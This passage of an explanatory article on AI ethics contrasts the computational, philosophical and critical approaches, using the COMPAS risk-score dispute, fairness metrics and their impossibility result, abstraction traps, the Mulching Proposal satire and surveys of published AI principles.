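# Critical approaches to AI ethics: power, oppression and the contrast with computational and philosophical approaches

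## What are the three approaches to AI ethics, and who divided the field this way?

AI ethics is the study of the moral and social effects of artificial intelligence systems and what people should do about them. Its researchers come from computer science, philosophy, law and the social sciences, and they often ask different questions about the same system. A small criminal case from Florida illustrates these differences.

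In the spring of 2014, 18-year-old Brisha Borden and her friend Sade Jones picked up a child's bicycle and scooter in a suburb of Fort Lauderdale, then dropped them when a woman ran after them shouting. Police arrested both for burglary and petty theft of the items, which were worth $80. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported in 2016 that Borden then received a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It rated her 8 out of 10, a high risk, but two years later she had no new charges. The county gave such scores to judges deciding on pretrial release. The recommended bond for each girl was $0, and the judge raised it to $1,000, even though Jones had no record and only a medium score. They spent two nights in jail. The judge later told the reporters that he did not remember the case or whether the scores had influenced him.

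A computational researcher would ask whether COMPAS wrongly marks Black defendants such as Borden as high risk more often than white ones, and how to correct the formula if it does. A philosophical researcher would ask whether a court may justly hold someone because of what a formula predicts about people who resemble her. A critical researcher would ask who ends up in jail because they can't pay $1,000, why those people come into contact with the police and courts so often, and whether a score, even an accurate one, helps keep that arrangement in place.

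### The 2022 division and its authors

Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) sorted AI ethics into "three overlapping categories: computational, philosophical, and critical" in their conference paper *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*. The computational approach defines values such as fairness mathematically and uses those definitions to measure or correct systems. The philosophical approach evaluates systems using moral or political theories, principles and arguments. The critical approach examines how a system rests on, reinforces or could change unequal power and oppression.

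Birhane and colleagues' abstract distinguishes the three categories by their scholarly origins: work grounded in "Western canonical philosophy", work that uses mathematical and statistical methods, and work that grew out of critical studies of data, algorithms and information. In the body of the paper, they instead characterise critical work by what it does, which is to question historical and social oppression, challenge existing inequalities of power, and identify the harm a system does in a particular setting or to a particular group. A statistician's work could therefore fit this description of critical work even if it did not grow out of those critical studies.

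A paper can fit more than one category, which is presumably part of what "overlapping" allows for. One of the papers they single out for some praise, by Fogliato and co-authors in 2021, is a statistical study of racial bias in arrest records, which are often used to build courtroom risk scores. It fits two of the categories because it also discusses how police respond to crime in segregated, mostly Black areas. Other writers have divided the field differently. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) distinguishes ethics *and* AI, ethics *in* AI and ethics *of* AI, while *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) describes a split between the moral status of machines and the biases of algorithms.

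Birhane and colleagues also argued that critical approaches "hold the most fruitful and promising way forward", judged by the standard of "benefiting the most disproportionately impacted groups at the margins of society". They thus ranked critical work above computational and philosophical work by what each does for the people whom AI harms most. They defended this ranking with a conceptual argument about abstraction and power, and surveyed 526 conference papers to gauge how much attention these people get in the field.

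Six of the seven advocates of critical scholarship listed computing departments as their affiliations, rather than departments of sociology or cultural studies. Abeba Birhane, Elayne Ruane, Thomas Laurent and Anthony Ventresque were at University College Dublin's computer science school, and Birhane was also at the Mozilla Foundation. Matthew S. Brown was in computer science at Bucknell University, and Christopher L. Dancy was in industrial engineering and computer science at Penn State. The seventh, Johnathan Flowers, was in a philosophy department, then at American University.

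These researchers' backgrounds are more mixed than their departments suggest, though. Ventresque, who supervised the doctoral work of Birhane, Laurent and Ruane, holds two philosophy degrees as well as a doctorate in computer science, according to the Complex Software Lab he now leads at Trinity College Dublin. Penn State lists Dancy as a professor of African American studies as well as of engineering, and he draws on both cognitive science and Black studies. California State University, Northridge, where Flowers now teaches, lists his fields as African American philosophy, Japanese aesthetics, American pragmatism, and the philosophy of disability and of technology.

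Birhane came to AI ethics through cognitive science. Her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021), combines research on embodied cognition and complex systems with Black feminist thought to argue that machines cannot predict complex human behaviour precisely. One section, already titled "The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics", contains much of the later paper's case against abstraction, but not yet the three categories. She has since founded the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. According to RAI UK's *Dr Abeba Birhane*, she leads the lab and does research on audits of AI models and their training data.

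### The vocabulary of the critical approach

The comparative claim is about marginalised groups, which have less social, economic or political power than others, often because of race, gender, class, disability or colonial history. Deaf people, for example, are marginalised where schools, courts and employers rely on speech. A marginalised group can also be a majority, as Black South Africans were under apartheid.

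Critical researchers also speak of power asymmetries, meaning lasting inequalities in who can affect whom. COMPAS is an example. Its maker, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. Some were personal, such as whether a parent had ever gone to jail or how many of the defendant's friends took illegal drugs. Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of the formula that turned the answers into a score, but withheld the details as proprietary. So the company could affect whether defendants went home, but defendants couldn't check how it had calculated their scores.

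Systemic oppression is disadvantage that the normal working of institutions, laws and customs imposes on a group, whether or not anyone intends it. Birhane and colleagues give an early example from Kansas City, where the police department began using a computer in the 1960s to help decide where to send officers. The system used the race of the people arrested and the number of crimes in each area. Because laws and housing practices in the United States had segregated neighbourhoods by race, this led to heavier surveillance of the city's Black residents. Officers tend to record more crime where they patrol more, so the resulting data can be used to justify continuing the same patrols, even if no one involved intends harm.

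Removing race from the data does not necessarily break the loop, because other questions can still carry the effects of unequal hiring and housing into the score. None of the 137 COMPAS questions is about race. But Tim Brennan, who co-founded Northpointe, told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy.

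A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, institutions and rules through which it acts. Another risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), illustrates this better because researchers have tested it on real judges. Dozens of US jurisdictions now provide it to judges, according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. The formula is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning the numbers into a recommendation.

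What happens next depends on the court. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a judge at a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, chooses between cash bail and release on the person's own recognisance, which requires no cash, and can add conditions such as drug testing. The judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier report on the same court. The four Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied held no live hearing at this stage. Judges decided from a file containing the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and whatever criminal history they chose to look up, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer.

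The Utah researchers randomly assigned defendants so that judges saw the PSA for some and not for others. When judges did not see it, they imposed cash bail where it would have recommended release in 52.7 per cent of all cases. When they did see it, they imposed cash bail despite a release recommendation in 46.1 per cent. Among only the cases where the PSA favoured release, judges imposed cash bail in roughly 72 per cent when they saw the recommendation and about 80 per cent when they did not. The score seems to have changed some decisions, but anyone who studied only the formula would have been badly wrong about who had to pay bail.

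### How the field came about

Criticism of computers as instruments of power is much older than the phrase "AI ethics". The best-known early critic is Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who became famous for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an article in MIT's newspaper, reports that he designed the first computerised banking system before he came to the university in the 1960s.

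Banking became one of his main examples. Birhane and colleagues credit his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, with the argument that the computer had been "a fundamentally conservative force" from the beginning. On this view, an institution in difficulty may have to change how it is organised and who runs it, but a computer lets it avoid those changes and keep its hierarchy. The claim is hard to test because it concerns changes that did not happen, but a critical researcher would now ask whether the same is true of the Florida bail court. Broward County adopted COMPAS in 2008 because its jails were overcrowded and it did not want to build another one.

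Asaro (2023), in *Politicizing Data*, describes the history of AI ethics as a mix of competing visions. In an excerpt published by Public Seminar, he traces the field's roots to machine ethics and robot ethics. Researchers there asked whether a computer could be programmed to make ethical decisions, whether a machine could feasibly calculate which act has the best total consequences, as utilitarianism requires, and whether a sufficiently complex system should have rights. When companies began testing self-driving cars in the 2010s, the same interests led people to revisit the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to kill one person to save several.

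Asaro thinks the revival was largely a distraction, although he grants that it made the public aware that automated systems would face hard moral choices. He is a participant in these disputes as well as their historian. He co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and he regards the focus on far-off dangers from AI as a way of avoiding present ones. Someone who works on machine ethics would probably give a more favorable account.

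During the same decade, another body of work examined systems already in use. In the landmark investigation, ProPublica reporters obtained the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 47.7 per cent of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, disputed the analysis and defended the test as accurate.

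Two years later, in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. According to Birhane's summary, the programs did best on lighter-skinned men and worst on darker-skinned women. The same year, Safiya Umoja Noble published a book on how search engines repeat stereotypes about women of colour, and Virginia Eubanks published one on how automated welfare decisions harm poor Americans. These studies used quite different methods, from measuring error rates to interviews and historical research, but each examined a product or public service already in use.

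Buolamwini and Gebru's paper appeared in 2018 at the first conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, then called FAT* and later renamed FAccT. The other main venue, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), started the same year; *Abstracted Away* (2026) cites the call for papers for its ninth edition. Birhane and colleagues write that FAccT began much smaller than AIES and treated algorithms as parts of sociotechnical systems from the outset, while most papers at the first AIES were abstract. Asaro, in Public Seminar, describes FAccT in more technical terms, as the place where researchers took up the new evidence of discrimination, worked out how learning algorithms pick up and amplify biases in their data, and looked for ways to detect and reduce those biases.

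## How does computational AI ethics work, and what is it accused of missing?

In computational work on fairness, researchers usually choose a protected attribute, such as race or sex, and a fairness metric, a formula that compares an AI system's outputs or errors across groups. They then calculate the metric on past cases with known outcomes. If the gap between groups is too wide, they change the system and measure again.

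How wide a gap between groups is acceptable is often a matter of convention. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the usual practice as computing a single number and comparing it with a fixed threshold, such as the four-fifths rule from US employment law. Under that rule, if an employer selects one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate of another, regulators treat the gap as strong evidence of discrimination. An employer who interviews half of the men who apply would need to interview at least 40 per cent of the women to meet the rule.

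Researchers can correct a gap at three points. They can alter the training data, for instance by adding examples from an underrepresented group. They can change the training itself so that the program minimises a combination of inaccuracy and unfairness, and gives up some accuracy to become fairer. Or they can adjust the finished model's outputs, for instance by setting a different cut-off score for each group. An organisation that has bought its system from a vendor may only be able to adjust the outputs.

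### Two verdicts on COMPAS

The choice of metric can determine whether a system is judged fair. COMPAS, the risk score in Brisha Borden's case, became the standard example because its critics and its maker analysed the same defendants with different metrics and reached opposite conclusions.

Suppose a court treats every score above some cut-off t as high risk. Let S be the score, let Y be 1 if the defendant reoffends and 0 if not, and let R be the defendant's group, b or w. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives these definitions, among others:

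- Equal false positive rates: among people who do not reoffend, the score flags the same share of each group as high risk. P(S > t | Y = 0, R = b) = P(S > t | Y = 0, R = w).
- Predictive parity: among people whom the score flags, the same share of each group reoffends. P(Y = 1 | S > t, R = b) = P(Y = 1 | S > t, R = w).
- Calibration: at every individual score s, the same share of each group reoffends. P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = b) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = w).

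The false positive rate matters most to a defendant who will not reoffend, because it is the chance of being labelled high-risk anyway. Predictive parity matters to a judge deciding how seriously to take a label. Calibration is close to predictive parity, but a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given cut-off, because the "high risk" label covers several scores and the groups may be spread differently across them.

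COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labelled 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts medium and high scores as "higher risk", and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The counts for Black and white defendants were as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
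| Did not reoffend, scored higher | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, scored higher | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher-risk labels that were correct | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Share of the whole group that reoffended | 51.4% | 39.4% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias mainly on the two error rates. Northpointe, now called Equivant, objected that these rates take no account of the different shares of Black and white defendants who reoffend. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* introduces a technical report whose title claims "accuracy equity and predictive parity". ProPublica's own table supports the company's point, since a higher-risk label was correct only slightly more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Flores and co-authors, who criticized ProPublica separately, argued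 that calibration was the right test and found that COMPAS passed it.

Chouldechova checked these claims on ProPublica's data and found that each side was right about its own metric. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and it satisfied predictive parity at the cut-offs that mattered. But its error rates differed between groups across the whole range of cut-offs, so ProPublica's decision to count medium scores as higher risk did not cause the gap.

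ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, sex, prior crimes and future reoffending. This result is not fully independent of the comparison of error rates, because both compare people who had the same later outcome.

### Why no score could have satisfied both sides

Chouldechova's explanation requires only some counting. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

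FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates have to differ.

A score's flags can be equally reliable in two groups and still wrongly flag a larger share of the people who do not reoffend in one of them. For example, a score might have a PPV of 0.6 (60 per cent of its flags are correct) and an FNR of 0.35 (it misses 35 per cent of those who reoffend) in two groups of 3,000 people. In the first group, half reoffend. The score correctly flags 975 of these 1,500 people, but because only 60 per cent of its flags are correct, it also flags 650 of the 1,500 who do not reoffend, or 43 per cent. In the second group, 40 per cent reoffend. The score correctly flags 780 of these 1,200 people and wrongly flags 520 of the 1,800 who do not reoffend, or 29 per cent.

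A designer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 29 per cent, but another measure would have to change. If 60 per cent of flags must still be correct, the score can catch only 650 of the 1,500 reoffenders, and misses 57 per cent of them instead of 35. If it must still catch 975, 69 per cent of flags in that group have to be correct. That would require a more accurate score, and a judge would then have to interpret the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race. In practice, the conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the score produces no false alarms. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result at about the same time, for calibration and the average scores of people with the same outcome.

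Arithmetic explains the gap in false positive rates, but the gap can still lead to unequal punishment. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which everyone labelled high risk receives the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is then the distance between maximum and minimum multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rates differ by about 21 percentage points. If a high-risk label added ten months in custody, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about two months more on average than white defendants.

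Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in how ProPublica built its two-year datasets, which many later studies of fairness reuse. The identity holds whatever the numbers are, but the exact figures may be inaccurate. Also, p measures arrests, so even a score that is perfectly calibrated to it reproduces any bias in whom the police arrest.

### Five abstraction traps

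Computer scientists learn early to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs, and to ignore where the inputs come from and what people do with the outputs. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit works well for most software but goes wrong when the goal is fairness. In their view, fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers, so a tool considered apart from them can't be fair or unfair. Having invested in fairness research themselves, they call most individual papers "excellent on their own terms", but they criticize the general method and name five traps.

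The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. The vendor of a risk assessment tool might guarantee that its thresholds for low, medium and high risk keep racial disparity below some percentage. If judges follow the tool only some of the time, that guarantee may be wrong, and if they depart from it more readily for one race, the guarantee may be worthless. In the Utah trial described earlier, for example, judges often imposed cash bail despite a recommendation for release.

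The tool may also change how judges decide sentences, and a designer who overlooks this falls into the ripple effect trap. Selbst and colleagues list seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A score for the risk of reoffending bears mainly on incapacitation, or keeping dangerous people away from the public. A judge who sees such a score at every sentencing might gradually give incapacitation more weight because it is the only purpose with a number attached. Selbst and colleagues raise this as a possibility but do not show that it has happened.

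Programmers also prize code they can reuse, which leads to the portability trap. One well-regarded paper describes a "fair wrapper" that can go around any classifier, whether it predicts loan defaults or crime. But some fairness code rests on the assumption that the data are close to the truth, and some on the assumption that the groups are fundamentally alike, whatever the data show. Either assumption might be reasonable for one court or employer and wrong for the next. Selbst and colleagues compare this to the French-designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa because the engineers hadn't considered how villages shared generators or paid for electricity.

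The formalism trap is the assumption that mathematics can capture everything that fairness means. If an automated résumé screen wrongly passes a weak candidate, the employer holds an unnecessary interview, but if it wrongly rejects a strong candidate, she loses her chance at the job. A bail score that wrongly flags someone may keep him in jail. Which error matters most therefore depends on the setting, and mathematics alone cannot settle which of two conflicting metrics to use. Fairness can also depend on the reasons for a decision. US law generally lets an employer fire someone for many reasons but not because of her race, and a metric based only on who lost a job cannot be used to distinguish lawful firings from discriminatory ones.

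Finally, the solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best remedy may involve no technology. Pretrial tools often predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, which can simply be a sign of poverty. People miss hearings because they have no transport or are confused about the time and place. A court that wants better attendance might achieve more by paying bus fares and sending reminders than by making the score fairer.

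Some of these traps are harder to avoid than others. A researcher can reduce the framing and ripple effect problems by studying what judges actually do. Selbst and colleagues similarly recommend including at least one social element, such as an institution, in the model. The drawback is that a tool fitted to one court no longer transfers easily to another. More data will not solve the formalism problem, because people disagree about what fairness requires.

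The claim that fairness cannot be meaningfully applied to a tool on its own seems too strong. When a court follows a score closely, as in Chouldechova's simple policy, unequal errors in the score lead to unequal time in jail. The error rates are then good but partial evidence about the court's fairness.

### Does "debiasing" hide the causes?

Building on the abstraction traps, Birhane and colleagues argue that "debiasing" a dataset can do more harm than good, because it creates the illusion that the problem is solved and discourages work on its causes, which are often structural. It also locates the problem in the data rather than in the institutions that produced them. They do not test their claim about how people behave after a technical fix.

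A mathematical proof that an algorithm is fair can be misleading. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that tells a judge it has such a proof. The claim could be true under one of the three main definitions of fairness, but a judge who had never heard of the other two would have no reason to ask about them.

The closest thing to a test is *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to study early warning systems. These systems predict who will finish a course so that advisers can contact those who may not. Colleges usually buy them and cannot alter the model, so the study simulated this restriction and tried six corrections that work from outside the model. A false positive here is a struggling student who the system predicts will succeed, and who therefore never appears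 on an adviser's list. A false negative is a student who is doing fine but is flagged as at risk, and who takes up a scarce appointment.

The corrections moved these errors from group to group without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. Small marginalised groups remained poorly served. McConvey and colleagues call the result "fairness theatre", since the figures on a college's dashboard can converge while students fare no better or worse than before. This supports the first half of Birhane and colleagues' charge, though only for one college under simulated conditions. It provides little evidence about the second half, because nobody measured whether an improved dashboard makes a college less interested in why some students struggle.

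The research literature is narrow in the way critics describe. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems published at leading venues over ten years. Of these, 155 (82 per cent) defined bias only in mathematical or technical terms. Only 20 recommended ways to put their findings into practice in real systems, although the field's main selling point is that it produces usable fixes.

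### The Mulching Proposal

Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) attack fairness checks through satire in *A Mulching Proposal*. The paper is a mock audit of an algorithm for Logan-Nolan Industries, an invented company that turns elderly people into food. The algorithm uses social media data to find people with few social ties and a vision system to pick out those who look over 60, and drones then collect them. The auditors apply the principles of fairness, accountability and transparency.

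"A Mulching Proposal" begins with fairness and finds that the system selects 44.6 per cent of white cisgender men in the sample to be killed, but only 11.2 per cent of African-American cisgender women and between 0.7 and 3.4 per cent of the transgender and non-binary groups. The company's engineers follow the textbook advice and add data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour. The system then selects between 41 and 57 per cent of every group. The rate for white cisgender men has not changed, so the system has become fairer by killing more people in the other groups.

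For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object. Relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards, and if they win, the company supplies a replacement elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone recites the variables behind the decision, including the number of birthday cards the person received from relatives. The mock auditors concede in the discussion that a reader might think the real problem is that "they're making people into sausage".

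The satire shows that a system can pass all three kinds of check and still be monstrous, because each check takes the system's purpose as given. It does not show that the checks are useless when the purpose is defensible. Mulching is obviously wrong, but people disagree about whether courts should use risk scores at all. Most fairness researchers would presumably reply that they never meant their metrics to settle that question. This reply has some force, but a company in Logan-Nolan's position could still publish an audit showing that its system passed.

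Keyes and Hutson returned to the theme seven years later with new co-authors in *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), which satirizes pluralistic alignment, the effort to make language models reflect the values of many different communities. Each community states whom it would like to mulch, and the invented product scores well if the rate at which each group is mulched matches that preference. The metric no longer includes equal treatment of groups. In a serious note, Hong and colleagues say that they do not consider all alignment work evil, but they object to treating the design of values as a technical problem when that lets harmful systems continue.

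### Four uses for computing

Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), mostly computer scientists, had already tried to answer the broader criticism in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*. They accept that technology cannot solve injustice by itself, and that a technical fix can displace more ambitious reform. For example, a college that equalises its offers of admission across groups may feel less pressure to support better high schools in poor neighbourhoods. But they argue that computing is still useful to people who want fundamental change, and describe four roles for it.

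The first role is diagnosis, or measuring a problem without promising to solve it. Latanya Sweeney showed that searches for first names common among African Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements about arrest records. Abebe and colleagues suggest that formal definitions of fairness are also best understood as diagnostic. On that view, ProPublica's error rates revealed something true about the Florida scores, even though no formula could have removed every disparity. The danger is that people start to treat the measure as the goal. Regulators meant the four-fifths rule as a guideline for spotting discrimination, but some employers now enforce it strictly while overlooking other kinds of discrimination.

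Computing can also act as a "formalizer", because a programmer has to state exactly what an institution wants. Suppose a government wants to protect families from sudden losses of income. It could minimise the number of families who fall into hardship, or the risk to the family that is worst off. Abebe and others found that these similar-sounding goals can rank households for help in exactly opposite orders. A vague promise to help those at risk would hide this choice. Stating the goal precisely lets the public debate it, provided that officials disclose it and do not simply choose whichever goal fits the available data.

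Computing can serve as rebuttal by showing that a plan will not work. US immigration officials once wanted an algorithm to judge whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". A group of computing experts told them that no method could assess this reliably, and the agency later dropped the plan. Abebe and colleagues also count the impossibility result as rebuttal, because it exposes a limit of all risk scores and of human risk estimates. But pointing out a flaw can also lead people to fix it. If critics complain only that police facial recognition makes more mistakes with darker-skinned people, the police can buy a more accurate system, which some of those critics would consider worse.

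The last role is synecdoche, the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book on welfare algorithms is really about poverty, and it probably found more readers than a book on poverty policy would have. However, people may attend to the technology instead of the wider problem. When a Finnish company had prisoners label text to train an AI system, the story ran mostly in the technology press, although cheap prison labour is much older than computers.

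This is a good defence of measurement, but a weaker one of the next step, in which researchers adjust a system until the numbers look acceptable. The charge about "debiasing" applies to that step. Abebe and colleagues more or less concede this when they say that diagnostic studies are less likely to become a substitute for broader change because they don't claim to be solutions.

### Measuring the circumstances as well as the person

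Recent computational work has tried to improve the measurements. Ferrara's thesis uses statistical tests that account for group size instead of comparing one number with a fixed threshold. In a subgroup of ten people, a single decision moves the selection rate by ten percentage points, so a fixed threshold flags random variation, while in a large group it can miss a real disparity. He also studies how recommendation systems concentrate attention within networks. He calls this work "structural", but the structures are mostly connections and rankings. Better statistics would also not satisfy someone who objects to the purpose of the system.

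*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2025) answers the critics more directly. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote it, had earlier argued that a "fair" distribution may mean little if nobody addresses the underlying inequalities of power. Tang and colleagues agree that fairness research has largely missed structural injustice, which they attribute to describing people only by attributes such as race and sex. They propose measuring social determinants, which are conditions of a place or institution that social forces have shaped, such as the funding of local schools. A postcode does not count because it only labels an area, whereas a government can improve the schools there. Standard datasets often leave this information out. The widely used Adult dataset, for example, contains no addresses.

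They also argue that corrections based on race alone can create new injustice. In their simplified model of college admissions, minority applicants are relatively concentrated in the poorer of two regions because of past injustice. Applicants' preparation depends on their region and, within each region, not on race. If a college with a fixed number of places equalises admission rates by race, it has to raise its admission standard for majority applicants, including those from the poor region, who went to the same underfunded schools as their minority neighbours. According to *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), some critics of fairness metrics would prefer "affirmative" algorithms. Those algorithms face the same difficulty, at least if they go by race alone.

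The result depends heavily on the assumption that race makes no difference to preparation once the region is known. If teachers in the same school expect less of Black pupils, or the police stop them more often on the way to school, the model leaves out part of the injustice it is meant to capture. Tang and colleagues also analyze US census data and breast cancer screening in an American healthcare system. Their proposal seems the most promising revision of formal fairness work so far, because it directs attention to conditions that someone could change. Researchers must still decide which differences between places are injustices and which of those injustices a college or a court has a duty to make up for.

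## How does philosophical AI ethics work, and what is it accused of missing?

Moral and political philosophers have traditionally worked out which inequalities are unjust and who has a duty to correct them. Philosophers who study AI often take a theory of what makes an action or institution right and apply it to a particular system. These theories can disagree, so the conclusion depends a great deal on which one the philosopher starts from.

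### One welfare decision under three theories

In 2021 Amsterdam began an experiment with Smart Check, an algorithm that flagged welfare applications for staff to investigate before approval. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch public record, lists three assessments of the algorithm's impact, including one on human rights. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, describing an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that early tests showed bias and that the city then revised the algorithm. In a live pilot, the revised algorithm was ineffective and still biased, including against women, and the city scrapped it.

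A system that is both unfair and ineffective is wrong under nearly any moral theory, but the theories differ on a system that works. Suppose the city now investigates 1,000 honest applicants a year, 200 of them single mothers. A new algorithm would catch just as much fraud while investigating only 500 honest applicants, but 300 of those would be single mothers.

A consequentialist judges the algorithm by its results. It would impose an investigation on 100 more single mothers and spare 600 other applicants one. If those are the only effects, she would reject it only if an investigation harmed a single mother more than six times as much as it harmed anyone else. She would also consider indirect effects, such as whether fear of an investigation stops people from applying for money they need.

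A deontologist believes that people have rights that a greater total benefit cannot override. The philosopher Jorgensen defends one candidate, a right to individualised judgment, in a journal issue that *The Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (Zimmermann, Vredenburgh and Lazar, 2022) introduces. Writing about criminal courts, Jorgensen argues that a risk score respects this right only if the factors behind it are transparent and within the person's control, and the people who bear the burden of a factor gain more than they lose from its use. Applied to welfare, this test might permit the city to flag someone for failing to declare income, but probably not to flag a woman for raising a child alone.

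Deontologists also tend to care about whether people can respond to a decision made about them. Since February 2026, UK law has given people the right to receive information about significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, notes that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI heavily influences the outcome. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the UK welfare department is testing a model that picks benefit claims for review, and says that staff will make all the decisions. If staff do more than sign off, claimants picked by the model may not have these particular rights. A deontologist could reasonably ask why a claimant is owed less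 of an explanation because an official was also involved.

The third theory comes from John Rawls, the American political philosopher. Rawls asked which rules people would choose for society's main institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy. Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, applies Rawls's answer to AI in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that a system that helps to run such an institution needs a justification that citizens can accept despite their different beliefs. It must also respect their basic liberties and support fair equality of opportunity, so that people of similar ability have similar prospects whatever their race, sex or class. Under what Rawls called the difference principle, any inequalities must benefit the worst-off as much as possible.

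Single mothers who apply for welfare are plausibly among the worst-off, and the hypothetical algorithm would leave them worse off than before. It therefore fails on Gabriel's reading, however many other people it spares. A harmless algorithm could also fail, because the difference principle requires comparing it with other possible designs. For example, software that finds people who qualify for benefits but have never applied might do more for the city's poor residents.

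### Agreement on principles

Most companies and governments publish a list of principles, such as fairness and transparency, rather than choosing a moral theory and working out its implications. Supporters of different theories can all accept these principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of guidelines for ethical AI, most of them published after 2016, and recorded which principles appeared in each.

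| Principle | Guidelines that mention it, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appears in every document, but five appear in more than half, which Jobin and colleagues describe as an emerging global convergence. They also found wide disagreement about what the principles mean and how to put them into practice. For example, their category of justice and fairness covers mentions of consistency, diversity, equality and redress. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits as a way to achieve transparency, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. A regulator and a software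 vendor could therefore both endorse transparency but disagree about whether the regulator may inspect the software.

The principles would not have settled the invented Amsterdam case, since both sides could appeal to fairness. The principles can also conflict with each other. To find out whether an algorithm disadvantages single mothers, the city has to record who the single mothers are, which a strict view of privacy might forbid.

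Lists of principles also leave out important subjects. Engineers can turn several of the popular principles into technical tasks, such as adding noise to a dataset to protect privacy or fitting a simpler model to explain a complicated one. Harms elsewhere in the supply chain are harder to handle this way. Only 14 of the 84 documents mention sustainability, although AI needs mines, data centres and a lot of electricity. A company can endorse all five of the common principles without asking what the people who label its training data earn, what automated monitoring does to animals on factory farms, or whether it should build the system at all. Private companies issued 19 of the documents, more than any other kind of organisation, and they have an obvious interest in leaving out that last question.

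AI ethicists discuss medical decisions and autonomous weapons even though these topics have their own branches of ethics. Labour, animals and the environment also have their own branches, but that is not a good reason for AI ethics to leave them out.

### Who is the universal person?

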